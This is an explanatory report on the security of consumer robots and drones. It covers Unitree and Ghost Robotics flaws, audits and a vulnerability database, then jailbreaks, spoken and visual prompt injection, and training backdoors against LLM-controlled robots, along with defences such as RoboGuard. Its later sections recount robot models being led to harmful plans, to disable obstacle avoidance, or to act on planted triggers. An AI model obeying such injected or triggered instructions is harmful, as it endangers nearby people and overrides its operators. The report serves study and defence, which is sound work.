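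Fixing the faults inside the robot required new firmware. When Laflamme published, The Hacker News could not confirm which version, if any, contained the fix. Then, on 1 September, Unitree released version 1.5.5.0, which reportedly blocks the attack. *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (Modern Robotics & A.I., 4 December 2026) reports that Laflamme says he has not checked the update himself. G1 EDU owners have good reason to install it, but nobody outside Unitree appears to have confirmed that it works.

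In *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next*, Paganini (2026) quotes Laflamme's warning that an intruder could switch off collision detection and that a machine weighing about 90 pounds could do serious damage if it ran into a child or stepped on someone's toe. Laflamme did not make the robot hit anyone, but the warning is a reasonable inference from root access and the robot's weight. Paganini also writes that the attack works on any G1 within range. That claim goes further than the evidence, because Unitree sells the G1 and the G1 EDU as separate models and nobody has confirmed that the flaws affect both.

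Unitree handled this report much better than the earlier ones. It did not act on the Go1 warning for more than a year, and it stopped answering Makris and Finisterre about UniPwn after about two months. This time it repaired the server within about two months, and Laflamme described working with its staff as close to ideal. He received a reward, which Paganini puts at $5,000 and Modern Robotics & A.I. at $6,700.

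### Testing the word "wormable"

Makris and Finisterre called UniPwn wormable, meaning that one infected robot could find and infect others without human help. Laflamme also called his Bluetooth attack wormable. OODA Loop's *Single voice command exposes humanoid robots to hijacking and cascading attacks* reports that a hijacked robot at GEEKCon infected another that was offline. There is little public evidence for these claims.

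| Case | Evidence of spread | Robots involved |
|---|---|---|
| UniPwn, September 2025 | None published; the demonstration restarted a robot | No second robot |
| GEEKCon, reported December 2025 | News reports that one robot took over another within minutes | Two |
| UniBLEed, August 2026 | The researcher's own test, with both robots in one room | Two |

Laflamme's test is the strongest of the three, because he published a technical account that other specialists can examine. The GEEKCon claim comes from second-hand reports, and Qu did not mention one robot infecting another when summarizing the Hamburg talk, which covered much of the same research. For UniPwn, spread was a prediction based on how the flaw worked. The prediction was reasonable, since the attack needed only Bluetooth and every affected robot had the same keys, but the researchers did not publish a test of it.

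A test with two robots can show that an attack passes from one machine to the next. For an outbreak, each infected robot must be near another vulnerable robot that is switched on and running affected firmware. Bluetooth usually reaches tens of metres at most, and less through walls, so an attack on the only humanoid in a home can't spread this way unless a neighbour has a vulnerable robot within range.

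As with a disease, an outbreak keeps growing only if each infected robot infects more than one other on average. If the average is one half and an attacker starts with ten robots, those ten infect five more, the five infect two or three, and the total levels off at about 20. If the average is two, the number of new infections doubles at each step until no vulnerable robots are left within reach. A laboratory or warehouse with dozens of G1s could reach that level, as Paganini suggests, but the outbreak would stop at the edge of the site unless someone moved an infected robot to another group.

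UniBLEed in its original form also depended on Unitree's server, because the attacker needed a separate key for each new robot. Unitree could therefore interrupt the spread everywhere at once. Laflamme says the July fix breaks the exact attack he tested. UniPwn's keys, by contrast, were already in every robot, so only new firmware on each machine could stop it.

There is no public record of an outbreak among robots in ordinary use. "Wormable" fairly describes what Laflamme tested, but that does not mean a robot epidemic is likely. Even a successful outbreak would not necessarily injure anyone. For example, an infected humanoid in an empty laboratory would have nobody within reach.

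A flaw in a maker's server can also expose many robots without an attack having to spread from one to another. Qu writes that the attack on the AI assistant, combined with a flaw in Unitree's cloud service, gave complete control over "any Unitree robot connected to the Internet". That claim comes from the researchers' own summary, and they probably did not test it on strangers' robots. If it is right, the server flaw put far more machines at risk than a Bluetooth worm would have.

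### Ghost Robotics' Vision 60

Similar flaws exist in the Vision 60, a rugged four-legged robot that the American company Ghost Robotics makes for armed forces and security teams, not consumers. INCIBE's *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (2026), published on 27 July, lists three flaws in version 5.5.0 of the robot's control app, all rated high.

The first flaw was a missing login, so anyone connected to the robot's internal Wi-Fi network could open its administration page, watch through its cameras, steer it and use its stop and emergency stop commands. The second let an intruder with a modified app join a session unnoticed while the real operator was still connected. The third let someone on the local network disconnect the operator and prevent them from regaining control.

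The third flaw may be the most dangerous for people near the robot, because the operator can't use an app's emergency stop if the app can no longer reach the robot. The advisory doesn't say whether a separate physical stop would still work. There are no reports of attacks using any of the three flaws.

Each of these attacks requires access to the robot's own network, which is hard to get on a guarded site. One of three flaws reported earlier was harder to contain. INCIBE's *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (October 2025) describes a control link with no encryption and no check on who was sending commands. An attacker could imitate the operator's tablet and take full control, and the robot accepted remote connections over mobile networks as well as Wi-Fi. That flaw scored 9.2, a critical rating. The other two were unprotected physical ports and login details stored in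 the app.

The two sets of flaws affected different software versions. Two of the researchers, Adrián Campazas Vega and Claudia Álvarez Aparicio, worked on both sets. Neither advisory lists a fix that operators could install, though Ghost Robotics may have fixed some of the flaws without telling INCIBE.

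## How common the flaws are: an AI-assisted audit and a public database

The public knows about the flaws in Unitree, Yarbo and DJI robots because someone chose to examine those machines. To learn whether such flaws are typical, researchers would have to test a random selection of robots and publish the results even for those that passed. No such study appears to exist. The best substitutes are a few audits covering several makers, and a public database that opened in December 2026.

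### IOActive's audit and the robot ransomware

In a 2017 study for IOActive, Cerrudo and Apa examined popular robots from five makers, including SoftBank's humanoids and Universal Robots' industrial arms, and control software from a sixth company, Asratec. They found nearly 50 vulnerabilities. Every robot they tested had several of the same weaknesses, such as unencrypted messages, services that required no password and default passwords that owners could not change. They thought one reason was that many robots begin as research projects and go on sale without added protection.

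The 2017 study's figure of 50 flaws is probably too low, because the researchers did not attempt a deep audit. They worked mainly on apps, firmware and other software, since some robots were too expensive or too hard to ship. SecurityWeek's *Robots Vulnerable to Cyberattacks* reports that they had not acquired any of the robots, while in the study they say only that some were missing. Either way, the study is better evidence about the robots' software than about what an intruder could make the machines do.

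The makers' response was poor. Four of the six replied, according to SecurityWeek, and only SoftBank promised fixes, without giving a date. SoftBank had still released none when the researchers published the technical details that August, Apa told Fortune. In 2026, Apa wrote for IOActive that two makers never delivered the fixes they had promised, and that one flaw took more than a year to fix. He did not mention the better response from Rethink Robotics, which appeared to have patched its main flaws in February 2017, the month the study came out (IOActive, 2017).

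In a 2018 demonstration, IOActive infected SoftBank's NAO and Pepper robots with ransomware, software that blocks a machine until its owner pays. The attack interrupted the robots' work and disabled their factory reset. A criminal could use this method to extort a shop or hotel that relies on a robot, without hurting anyone.

Other audits have found many flaws. Surve and colleagues cite tests of 15 robot platforms that revealed 114 security issues, an average of seven to eight per platform. They also scored three robots, including Pepper and Unitree's G1 EDU, on their defences against known attacks. The scores varied from 39.9% to 79.5%.

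### Three consumer robots and an AI agent

The most recent audit used AI for much of the work. In March 2026 Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, most of them from Alias Robotics, published *Hacking Consumer Robots in the AI Era*. Apa was a co-author, as was Laflamme, who later published UniBLEed. The team tested a Hookii Neomow lawnmower, a Hypershell X exoskeleton that helps its wearer walk, and a HOBOT S7 Pro window cleaner.

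Alias Robotics develops an open-source AI agent called CAI. For each robot, the team gave CAI the product name and access to the machine, but no manuals or earlier research. The agent looked for ways to connect to the robot, tested them for weaknesses and, where feasible, built working attacks to confirm its findings. People guided it throughout and stepped in for safety reasons when tests extended to the makers' servers.

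The team reported 38 vulnerabilities after about seven hours of the agent's time.

| Robot | Critical | High | Medium | Low | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hookii mower | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 9 |
| Hypershell exoskeleton | 9 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| HOBOT window cleaner | 3 | 7 | 5 | 2 | 17 |
| All three | 16 | 14 | 6 | 2 | 38 |

Six of the 38 findings are weaker than the rest. Two are possible breaches of European data protection law rather than software flaws. The team found two others only by reading code, inferred one from a chip's usual settings, and saw one once but could not reproduce it. The most serious findings on the mower and the window cleaner do not depend on these six. The team also assigned the severity ratings itself.

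The Hookii mowers, much like Yarbo's, all had the same credentials for the maker's message broker. The team could see 267 connected mowers and confirmed that it could send commands to any of them, but it does not describe moving a stranger's mower. It also noticed that an outside computer had been connected to the broker for 49 days and had downloaded about 725 megabytes. The team did not identify this computer, which could have belonged to an intruder, a contractor or the company itself.

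Hypershell's exoskeleton accepted Bluetooth connections from any device in range without a login, and some of its commands control the motors. However, the team describes no test on a wearer, and it found two of the flaws only by reading code, including a possible error in the motor settings. The team also found login details that opened the company's support mailbox, which held an estimated 3,300 emails.

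The window cleaner also accepted commands without a login, so someone nearby could probably turn off its suction while it was on a window. In his IOActive article, Apa gives a range of 70 metres for attacks on both the exoskeleton and the window cleaner. In the study, that figure comes from the data sheet for the window cleaner's radio module, not from a measurement.

The team tried to contact all three makers. Hypershell replied that it was "not pursuing vulnerability disclosure reports or external security research submissions". The study mentions no reply from the other two. The team chose not to request CVE numbers, arguing that the CVE system does little to get products fixed. But security agencies and large buyers use CVE records to track flaws, and a count based on those records will leave out these 38 flaws unless someone else registers them.

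All three robots had serious flaws, but three is a very small sample, and the team does not claim to have chosen them at random. Even a random sample of three would not rule out that most consumer robots are better than these. If only 37% of consumer robots had flaws this serious, three picked at random would all have them about one time in 20 (0.37³ ≈ 0.05).

### Has AI removed the need for expertise?

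Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues argue that robots are no longer protected by the specialist knowledge once needed to attack them, because "anyone with access to state-of-the-art GenAI tools" can now find and exploit such flaws in hours.

Their study did not test that claim. Robot security specialists ran the assessments, and no beginners tried to break into the same robots with or without the agent. The only direct comparison was with a separate human team, which examined the exoskeleton in about five hours and got similar results. This suggests that AI saves experts time, but not that it can replace their judgement. The study estimates that experts would have needed 33 hours for all three robots, far less than the "months" of research mentioned in its abstract. It also acknowledges that its timings are not controlled measurements.

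The flaws were also elementary. Connecting to a robot that requires no password takes little expertise. AI probably helps most with the harder task of working out which commands the robot accepts, as it did when Azdoufal studied the Romo's app. Alias Robotics also has a commercial interest in the conclusion, because it builds the agent and a defence product for robots, and the study recommends using AI to develop such defences further.

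Stronger evidence of AI's ability comes from outside robotics. According to iThome's *【資安日報】6月10日，Anthropic推出具有Mythos能力的Claude Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic at first gave its Claude Mythos Preview model only to selected software developers and financial companies, because the model was so good at finding flaws and combining them into attacks. Two months later, the company released an equally capable model to the public with added safeguards. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that in December 2026 Anthropic showed that Claude models could find 11 of 21 known "logic bugs" without hints. A logic bug makes software do the wrong thing without crashing, so it is hard for older automated tools to spot. One example is a server that doesn't check who owns a robot.

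Anthropic sells these models, but its own claims are not the only evidence for the results. The models also found previously unknown flaws, including one in Apple's macOS and one in an open-source security chip design, both of which now have patches. Attackers are using AI too. DIVD CSIRT, the response team of a Dutch institute that warns organisations about vulnerabilities, lists a 2026 case in which an attack involving AI agents breached the institute itself.

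AI has therefore very likely reduced the skill needed to attack a robot, but nobody has measured how much it helps beginners. A fair test would give a group of beginners the same robots, provide an AI agent to half the group, and compare how many people in each half gained control.

The same tools could help makers even more, because a maker has the source code and can repair what it finds. Seven hours of an agent's time costs very little compared with developing a robot, and all three makers in the study could have run a similar check before sale. Large software companies can repair flaws in great numbers. iThome reported that Microsoft's monthly update in June 2026 dealt with a record 568 flaws, although other organisations had registered 362 of them.

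A company that turns researchers away gets much less of this benefit. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues cite work in which AI reproduced attacks on published flaws for an average of $2.77 each. If attacks are that cheap, slow repairs become more dangerous, so the effect of AI on robot security depends heavily on how quickly makers fix the flaws researchers report.

### What the new database counts

On 2 December 2026 the Robotic Hacking Community, a group linked to the DEF CON hacker conference, opened a database of publicly disclosed flaws in robots, drones and the AI software behind them. Mayoral Vilches, Usategui San Juan and colleagues had presented an earlier database of robot flaws in *Introducing the Robot Vulnerability Database (RVD)* (2019) because they thought that general databases held too little information about robots and that some of it was biased.

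The security firm VicOne helped to build the new database. Its researchers also organise the group's hacking events, according to CTFtime, a website about hacking competitions. VicOne (2026) describes itself as a leader in security for "physical AI", so it has a commercial interest in whether robots seem dangerous. That interest matters most for figures that depend on judgement.

Modern Robotics & A.I. gives these results from the group's first analysis, which uses data up to 16 November 2026:

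| Finding | Records | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All types: attackable over a network or from nearby | 897 of 1,134 | 79.1% |
| Robots: attackable over a network with no login or user action | 167 of 255 | 65.5% |
| Robots: confirmed evidence of a fix | 127 of 255 | 49.8% |
| Robots: judged to have possible serious effects on physical safety | 81 of 255 | 31.8% |

Only eight of the 1,134 flaws require someone to touch the hardware. The remaining 229 presumably require some access to the device's software first. Fewer than a quarter of the records are specific to robots, so the 79.1% figure mostly describes other technology. The 167 robot flaws that need no login are better evidence that remote attacks on robots are a concern.

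Even when a flaw needs no login, an attacker may first have to get onto the home network or go through the maker's server, because home routers usually block connections that start outside the network. Not every such flaw lets an attacker control the robot's movement.

The repair figure is worse than the 90% the group found for AI software, but it doesn't mean that half of robot flaws are still unrepaired. A maker may have repaired a flaw without announcing it, especially if the fault was on its own server. Official information about repairs can also be wrong. In September 2026 CISA told owners of two Eufy robot vacuums, the Omni C20 and the Omni X10 Pro, to install version 1.6.4 or later. 日本時事新聞's *ロボット掃除機「Eufy」2機種に欠陥 米CISAが修正版の番号を訂正* (2026) reports that on 27 October CISA corrected the minimum version to 1.4.6 for the C20 and 3.1.36 for the X10 Pro. An X10 Pro running 1.6.4 or later, but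 not yet 3.1.36, would have wrongly seemed safe for several weeks.

A published fix also protects only the machines that receive it. *Hackers seize on vulnerable IoT devices to spy, pivot and route traffic* (Geller, 2026) describes a report that found known flaws with available patches were by far the biggest risk to connected devices. The share of robots still exposed could therefore be higher or lower than the database's repair figure suggests.

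The group says that the safety figure is its own assessment and not a count of proven attacks. The totals are not enough to work out how many records are safety-related, need no login and also lack a confirmed fix. The 167 and the 81 add up to 248, which is less than 255, so they may have no records in common, or all 81 may be among the 167. If the three characteristics were unrelated, about 27 of the 255 records would have all three. They probably are related, so someone would have to check the individual records to find the real number.

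### Why a share of flaws is not a rate of attacks

Each record in the database describes a flaw, regardless of how many machines have it. The Hookii team saw 267 mowers through the maker's broker. TechSpot's *Eiliko robot maker Energize Lab left its entire fleet of 68,000 robots* (2026) reports that Azdoufal could reach 13 million conversations across what appeared to be Energize Lab's entire active fleet. If each case had one record, the two would count equally, although the second involved about 250 times as many machines.

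This can make percentages very misleading. For example, a database might have ten records, nine of which describe remote flaws in a laboratory robot with 100 units in use. The tenth describes a flaw in a robot vacuum cleaner with 100,000 units in use, which attackers can exploit only by opening the case. An analyst could correctly report that attackers can exploit 90% of the flaws remotely, although 99.9% of the robots have no known remote flaw.

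Researchers also don't choose their targets at random. They buy robots they can afford, as Mayoral-Vilches said of Unitree, and may prefer remote flaws because these attract more attention and larger rewards. A maker that welcomes reports may have more recorded flaws than one that ignores them, even if its robots are safer.

To calculate a rate of attack, researchers would need the number of attacks over a given period and the number of robots in use. Makers could estimate both from their server logs, but they rarely publish them. Researchers can also set up a honeypot, a decoy device that records attempts to break in. Johnson (2026), in *Researchers continue to find serious vulnerabilities in internet connected refrigerators*, describes honeypots flooded with attacks and probes after the security firm VulnCheck disclosed 14 flaws in industrial refrigeration controllers. Attackers were already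 exploiting at least two of the flaws. There seem to be no comparable public results for consumer robots.

The refrigeration case shows that criminals attack obscure connected equipment, so obscurity won't reliably protect robots. But attackers usually aren't trying to injure anyone. Geller reports that they use hijacked devices to spy, reach other systems on the same network and route their internet traffic. An intruder with one of these aims would want the robot to keep behaving normally so that its owner didn't notice the intrusion.

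### Has anyone been hurt?

No malicious attacker is publicly known to have physically injured someone through a compromised consumer robot, even though the search for flaws has grown since 2017. In the clearest hostile case, strangers took over Ecovacs vacuums and frightened people but did not injure them. Firstpost reported in August 2017 that IOActive's researchers had found flaws but had seen no sign of hackers exploiting them.

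This absence of reports is evidence only to the extent that someone would have noticed and reported an attack. Suppose five such injuries had occurred, each with an independent 50% chance of becoming publicly known as an attack. The chance of hearing about none of them would be about 3%. If each had a 10% chance of becoming known, the chance of hearing about none would be about 59%. The 50% and 10% are illustrative, since nobody knows the true chance.

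A death or serious injury from a robot mower would probably bring in the police, lawyers and safety regulators, and the news would probably get out. Investigators might still blame a malfunction if the maker kept no record of remote sessions. Someone with a bruised ankle would probably never ask for an investigation. The lack of reports is therefore good evidence that serious attacks have not been common, but it is weak evidence that there have been no minor ones and almost no evidence about intruders who only watch.

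It is also a poor guide to the future. For most of the period since 2017, home robots were mainly light vacuum cleaners. Heavy mowers and humanoids have been in homes for a much shorter time, and the AI tools that can help someone hack these robots are also much newer.

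## Robots misled through their AI models

Researchers got into Yarbo's mowers and Unitree's humanoids through missing checks, shared passwords and software bugs. A robot that takes instructions in ordinary language has a further weakness, because someone can misdirect it even when its servers, passwords and firmware work as intended.

Many such robots use a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to plan their actions. The robot turns speech into text and adds the maker's standing instructions and a description of the surroundings. The model then writes a plan from a fixed list of actions, such as walking a certain distance or picking up an object, and ordinary control software turns each action into motor movements. Newer vision-language-action models turn camera images and an instruction directly into movement, without a written plan.

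In both designs, the owner's request, a bystander's remark and the words on a poster can all reach the model as the same kind of input. Language models cannot reliably separate instructions from data. UniPwn exploited the same weakness in Unitree's setup program.

A *jailbreak* is a request worded so that a model does something it would normally refuse. *Prompt injection* puts instructions into material that the model should treat only as information, such as a sign in front of its camera. A *backdoor* is a hidden behaviour that someone plants during training and that appears only when the input contains a chosen signal, called a trigger.

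Unitree's G1 uses a ChatGPT model to turn voice commands into actions. DARKNAVY took over the robot by speaking to it, which heise describes as a prompt injection. DARKNAVY then took control of the operating system, but misleading the model can be enough to make a robot move.

### RoboPAIR, 2024

*Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots* (2024) describes RoboPAIR, a program built by Alexander Robey, George Pappas and colleagues in which one language model writes requests to another, examines the responses and tries again. The researchers tested it on three systems: Dolphins, an Nvidia model for self-driving cars; the Clearpath Jackal, a small wheeled research robot that had OpenAI's GPT-4o as its planner; and Unitree's Go2 robot dog, whose voice mode appeared to use the older GPT-3.5. For each system they chose seven harmful actions, such as driving into pedestrians or blocking an emergency exit,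 and tried each one five times.

| System | Plain request | Fixed, hand-written jailbreak | RoboPAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphins | 5 of 35 | 33 of 35 | 35 of 35 |
| Jackal | 1 of 35 | 30 of 35 | 35 of 35 |
| Go2 | 3 of 35 | 31 of 35 | 35 of 35 |

The models refused most plain requests, so their makers' safety training had some effect. RoboPAIR succeeded every time, but the fixed wording worked almost as well, succeeding in 94 of 105 trials. An older tool designed for chatbots did much worse. It succeeded only five times on the Jackal, largely because the model complied but produced commands that did not fit the robot's software.

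The three perfect scores differ in strength as evidence. Dolphins only had to write a plan about a recorded driving scene, and no car moved. With the Go2, an attempt counted only if the robot physically carried out the action, but some of those actions were mostly harmless in themselves. For "bomb detonation", the robot had to walk forward a metre and sit down, which is dangerous only if it is carrying a bomb.

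The researchers also got the Go2 to switch off its own obstacle avoidance, which is more worrying because a safety feature that the model can turn off gives no protection from someone who has misled the model.

The researchers had full access to Dolphins' code and partial access to the Jackal's, but they could only exchange messages with the Go2's model, according to Penn Engineering's *It's Surprisingly Easy to Jailbreak LLM-Driven Robots*. None of the three manufacturers replied to requests for comment.

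GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o are now several generations old, so the 100% figure is not a reliable estimate of the failure rate of robots sold today. No repeat of the full test on the newest models appears to be public. Some accounts from 2026 probably describe earlier research rather than new evidence. GRASP Lab's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer* (2026) cites earlier research for its example of a robot that delivers an explosive device, and Barez (2026), in *AI robots can go rogue*, describes a very similar example as recent work.

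The weakness persists in newer models. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) cites experiments in which text jailbreaks could make commonly used vision-language-action models produce any movement they were capable of, often with lasting effects. It also describes BadRobot, a study that tested spoken attacks using 230 harmful requests and found three well-known research systems vulnerable.

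### The Unitree Go2 at Black Hat USA 2026

At Black Hat USA, a security conference held in August 2026, the team BT6 misdirected a Go2 using only what its camera and microphone picked up. Antipov (2026) writes in *Взлом? Не, просто поговорили — и робопес Unitree напал на человека*, an article on the Russian site SecurityLab, that the team did not need to steal a password, break into the controller or change the firmware. The tests used two versions of Gemini Robotics-ER, a Google model for robots.

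In one test, the model based its next action partly on phrases spoken near the robot, and the robot could then behave more aggressively. BT6 compared the robot's behaviour before, during and after the speech. The team also tried images, and in a separate demonstration a QR code in front of the camera noticeably changed the robot's behaviour.

BT6 describes three ways such a robot can fail. It may move against its original task or its safety rules. The attacker's material may in effect replace the operator as the source of commands. The robot may also ignore, delay or reinterpret later commands because of something it heard or saw earlier. The third failure could be the most dangerous for a person nearby, because the later command might be an order to stop.

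The article's headline says that the robot attacked a person, but the text describes aggressive behaviour and mentions no injury. Antipov gives no number of trials or success rate, so his account shows that the attack can work, but not how often. It is also unclear how closely the tested robot matched one sold in shops. The Go2's voice mode appeared to use an OpenAI model in 2024, so BT6 may have connected the Gemini models itself. If so, the result applies more to robots built on such models than to a standard Go2.

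UC Santa Cruz's *Misleading text can hijack AI-enabled robots* (2026) describes a study in which misleading text in the surroundings of autonomous systems took over their decisions. Steinberg and Gal (2026), in *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-controlled robots*, studied the use of false safety cues to interrupt a robot's work. They conclude that the fault is in the design and that rewording the model's instructions will not solve it, because a robot that passes any speech it hears straight to the model has "an avoidable security dependency".

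A maker that fixes this has to be careful about which speech the robot ignores. If the robot obeys only its owner's voice, a visitor might be unable to stop it. It would be safer to let anyone stop the robot and only authorised people start it, although a prankster could then keep interrupting its work.

### MuTRAP: a toy knife and a toy hand

An attacker plants a backdoor before the robot reaches its user. *MuTRAP* (Al Nahian, Altaweel and colleagues, 2025; accepted for the 2026 IROS robotics conference) studied a common arrangement in which many robots share one language model on a central server. Each robot adds a small set of trained settings that adapt the model to a particular job, such as household tasks. The researchers poisoned only the training of those settings and left the central model alone.

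In tests of seven open language models with two triggers each, the models wrote the complete harmful plan in 97.3% to 100% of cases when an instruction contained a trigger. Without a trigger, they behaved normally at least 99.4% of the time.

The team also ran five of the models through six everyday tasks in a simulated home, with no trigger present. On average, the poisoned versions completed slightly more tasks than the clean ones, for example 56.8% against 53.2% for GPT-2 Large. Results on single tasks varied widely in both directions, so poisoning probably did not improve the models. An owner watching the robot do ordinary chores would have had no reason to suspect anything.

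The high success rates are for written plans, not physical movements. To show that a robot could carry out such a plan, the team used a UR5e arm on a wheeled Segway base, with toy fruit, a toy knife and a toy hand on a table. They instructed the robot to serve an apple and included a trigger word in the instruction. The robot picked up the knife and made a cutting movement at the hand. This was a staged demonstration, and the study does not report how many physical trials the team ran. The trigger was in a text instruction, but a robot that transcribes speech could also receive one by voice.

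All seven models were small, with at most about eight billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). The leading commercial models are much larger, and the study does not show whether the attack would work as well on them.

Bühler and Schutera (2026), in *!Imperio, smolVLA*, found a similar weakness in a small vision-language-action model that controlled a real robot. A few poisoned training recordings among more than 300 clean ones were enough to make the robot freeze in one position when a trigger word appeared, so that it never completed its task of picking up an object and putting it down. Without the trigger word, it succeeded about half the time, however much of the data the researchers had poisoned. The experiment shows that an attacker may need very little influence over the training data, although a frozen arm is much less dangerous than one holding a knife.

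### How likely is this in a home?

Many home robots, such as vacuums and mowers that accept only a fixed list of commands, are not exposed to these attacks because they have no language model to mislead. For robots that do have one, the danger depends on what access an attacker needs.

To jailbreak a robot, a person must be able to talk or write to it as its user does. In a home, that usually means the owner, the family and their guests. An owner who jailbreaks a robot to hurt someone is repurposing it. A stranger who has broken into the owner's account may be able to steer the robot directly, without a jailbreak.

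*Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (2026), another survey, argues that methods such as RoboPAIR need a lot of computing power and significant access to the model. These requirements limit attackers less than it seems, because the RoboPAIR team prepared its requests elsewhere and then read them to the Go2 through Unitree's phone app, and the fixed wording needed no automated search.

Prompt injection is the easiest of the three to attempt, because the attacker only has to speak within earshot of the robot or put text in its camera's view. In a home, that mostly limits attackers to people the owner has let in. A robot in a shop, a hospital or a street is near strangers all day, so the risk there is much higher.

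To plant a backdoor, an attacker must influence the training data or process, and someone must later get the trigger into an instruction. This is a form of supply-chain tampering, and a household has no practical way to detect it. A maker that records and checks its own data is hard to attack this way, but a hobbyist who trains a robot on recordings shared by strangers is much more exposed. Bühler and Schutera warn that open-source robotics places a lot of trust in such contributions.

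No one appears to have publicly reported an attack of these kinds on a household robot. For the next few years, a missing ownership check on a manufacturer's server is probably a bigger threat to most homes, because an attacker can exploit it remotely.

### Checking the plan before the robot moves

Most of the defences that researchers tested in 2025 and 2026 check the planning model's output without changing the model itself. The best documented is RoboGuard, which Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues developed after the RoboPAIR study and described in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (2025).

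RoboGuard first gives a separate language model general safety rules, such as not harming people, and the robot's current map of its surroundings. The model turns these into precise limits for that place, for example that the robot must not drive to the spot where a person is standing. It does not receive the user's request, so a jailbreak in the request cannot affect it. Conventional software then checks the robot's proposed plan against the limits and replaces the plan if it breaks them.

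In simulation, with 210 trials for each type of attack, RoboGuard cut RoboPAIR's success rate from 92.3% to 2.3%. When the attacker could see the internal workings of both RoboGuard and the map, 5.2% of attacks succeeded. On a real Jackal robot, RoboPAIR succeeded with all 35 harmful instructions without RoboGuard and with none when RoboGuard was running. With RoboGuard, the robot still completed all the safe tasks, both in simulation and on the real Jackal.

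No failures in 35 trials is a good result, but it doesn't prove that the defence is perfect. If the true failure rate were 8%, 35 independent trials would still show no failures about one time in 20. Even a low failure rate matters if an attacker can keep trying. At 2.3% per attempt, an attacker who made 30 independent attempts would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once.

The failures came from the language model that writes the limits, since the conventional software reliably enforces whatever limits it receives. The model sometimes missed subtle dangers, such as that a hammer can be a weapon. RoboGuard also depends on an accurate map. In one test, someone told the robot to find a person and collide with them. No limit applied until the robot detected the person, and then RoboGuard blocked the approach. RoboGuard may not intervene if the robot never detects the person or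 if an attacker has corrupted the map.

Other teams use a language model to judge whether a plan is harmful. In *PROTEA*, Altaweel, Al Nahian and colleagues (2026) gave six models household plans, some with harmful steps hidden among ordinary ones. When the models read each plan as a whole, the best caught 95.5% of the harmful plans and the worst caught 50.7%. The hardest harm to detect was throwing away important items, such as keys or a phone.

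Checking one step at a time helped the three weakest judges but made the other three so cautious that they flagged harmless actions, such as walking towards a bin. One of these three, Grok-3-mini, caught no more of the harmful plans, and the share of its alarms that were correct fell from 92.9% to 68.9%. In a real home, where almost every plan is harmless, an even larger share of alarms would be false, and an owner who sees enough false alarms may switch the check off.

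Two other tests had encouraging results. *RoboSafe* (2025) checks each proposed action against what the robot observes and has already done. It held the average success rate of one kind of jailbreak to 5.22%. In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025), a second model checked the first model's answers, in some versions against a written set of rules. The best versions gave the right answer every time on a test based on RoboPAIR, though random guessing would have scored 57.1% and no attacker was trying to fool the models.

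These percentages come from different robots and attacks, so they can't be used to rank the defences. The developers also tested their own systems. The published results for RoboGuard and RoboSafe cover jailbreaks, so they give little evidence of how well either would stop BT6's attack through the camera and microphone. Plan checkers should in principle also catch a backdoored plan, because they examine what the robot is about to do, regardless of the cause.

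### Refusal as the only barrier

Several research groups now argue that a model's refusals should never be the only safeguard against a robot carrying out a dangerous instruction. In *Beyond alignment* (*Science Robotics*, 2026), Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues call for layers of protection that take account of the situation. Pappas, the senior author, gives the example of pouring hot water, which is fine over a mug but dangerous over someone's hand. A chatbot can refuse almost any request for bomb-making instructions, but a list of forbidden requests can't determine when it is safe for a robot to pour hot water.

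A model's refusal may not stop the robot. *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* describes cases in which a model refuses in words but still writes the harmful plan. If the software passes that plan to the motors without checking for a refusal, the robot will carry it out.

The *Science Robotics* team recommends clearer rules for the model, training data that covers safety, and checks at several stages. "Safety can't rest on a single guardrail at the end", co-author Hamed Hassani told GRASP Lab. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World*, a position paper, also argues for separate safeguards. It considers separately whether an action is physically safe, whether it makes sense in context and whether it respects what people want.

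Barez, a co-author of the *Science Robotics* paper, goes furthest in wanting protection that does not depend on the AI, including a physical emergency brake and zones around people that a robot's arms cannot enter. The evidence supports him on injuries from impact. The AI model had control over the Go2's obstacle avoidance and switched it off, which it could not have done to a motion limit outside its control.

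Limits on speed or force cannot prevent every kind of harm, however. Altaweel and colleagues had a real robot arm throw away a container of medicine, which such limits would not have stopped. Preventing that requires a check that takes into account what the object is and why someone needs it, and the best such checks still miss some harmful plans.

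## Geofencing and Remote ID: what built-in drone limits can do

Barez wants robots to have physical limits that no instruction can override. DJI's drones had a software version of this, called geofencing, for years. Until recently, they would not take off beside a major airport unless DJI had approved the flight. DJI has since replaced these blocks with warnings, and governments rely more on Remote ID, which identifies a drone but does not stop it. Geofencing and Remote ID are both aimed at the person flying the drone, so neither protects an owner from a hacker.

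### How the two tools work

A drone with geofencing works out its position from satellite signals and compares it with a stored map of restricted areas. A hard limit prevents the drone from taking off inside a restricted area and stops it at the edge if it approaches from outside. If the limit is only a warning, the app shows an alert and the pilot decides whether to continue. Airports stay in one place, but authorities may close the airspace around a wildfire or a football match at short notice, and either kind of limit works there only if the drone's map includes the closure.

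A drone with Remote ID repeatedly broadcasts a short message by Wi-Fi or Bluetooth, which anyone nearby with a compatible receiver can pick up. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes the American version in *Actions Needed to Better Support Remote Identification in the National Airspace* (2024). The message contains an identification number and the drone's position, altitude and speed. It also gives the operator's position if the maker built Remote ID into the drone, or the take-off point if the owner added a separate broadcast module. It does not include the owner's name, which the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) holds in a registration database that is generally closed to the public.

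### DJI replaces blocks with warnings

DJI introduced geofencing in 2013, when few countries had detailed rules for consumer drones and no regulator had asked for it. DJI (2025) says the aim was to prevent people from unintentionally flying near places like airports, prisons and government buildings. In January 2024 the company began replacing the blocks in the UK and several EU countries, including Belgium, Germany and France. Estonia, Finland and Luxembourg followed that June, and the rest of the EU in January 2025. DJI made the change in the United States on 13 January 2025, when it turned its no-fly zones into "Enhanced Warning Zones" based on FAA maps.

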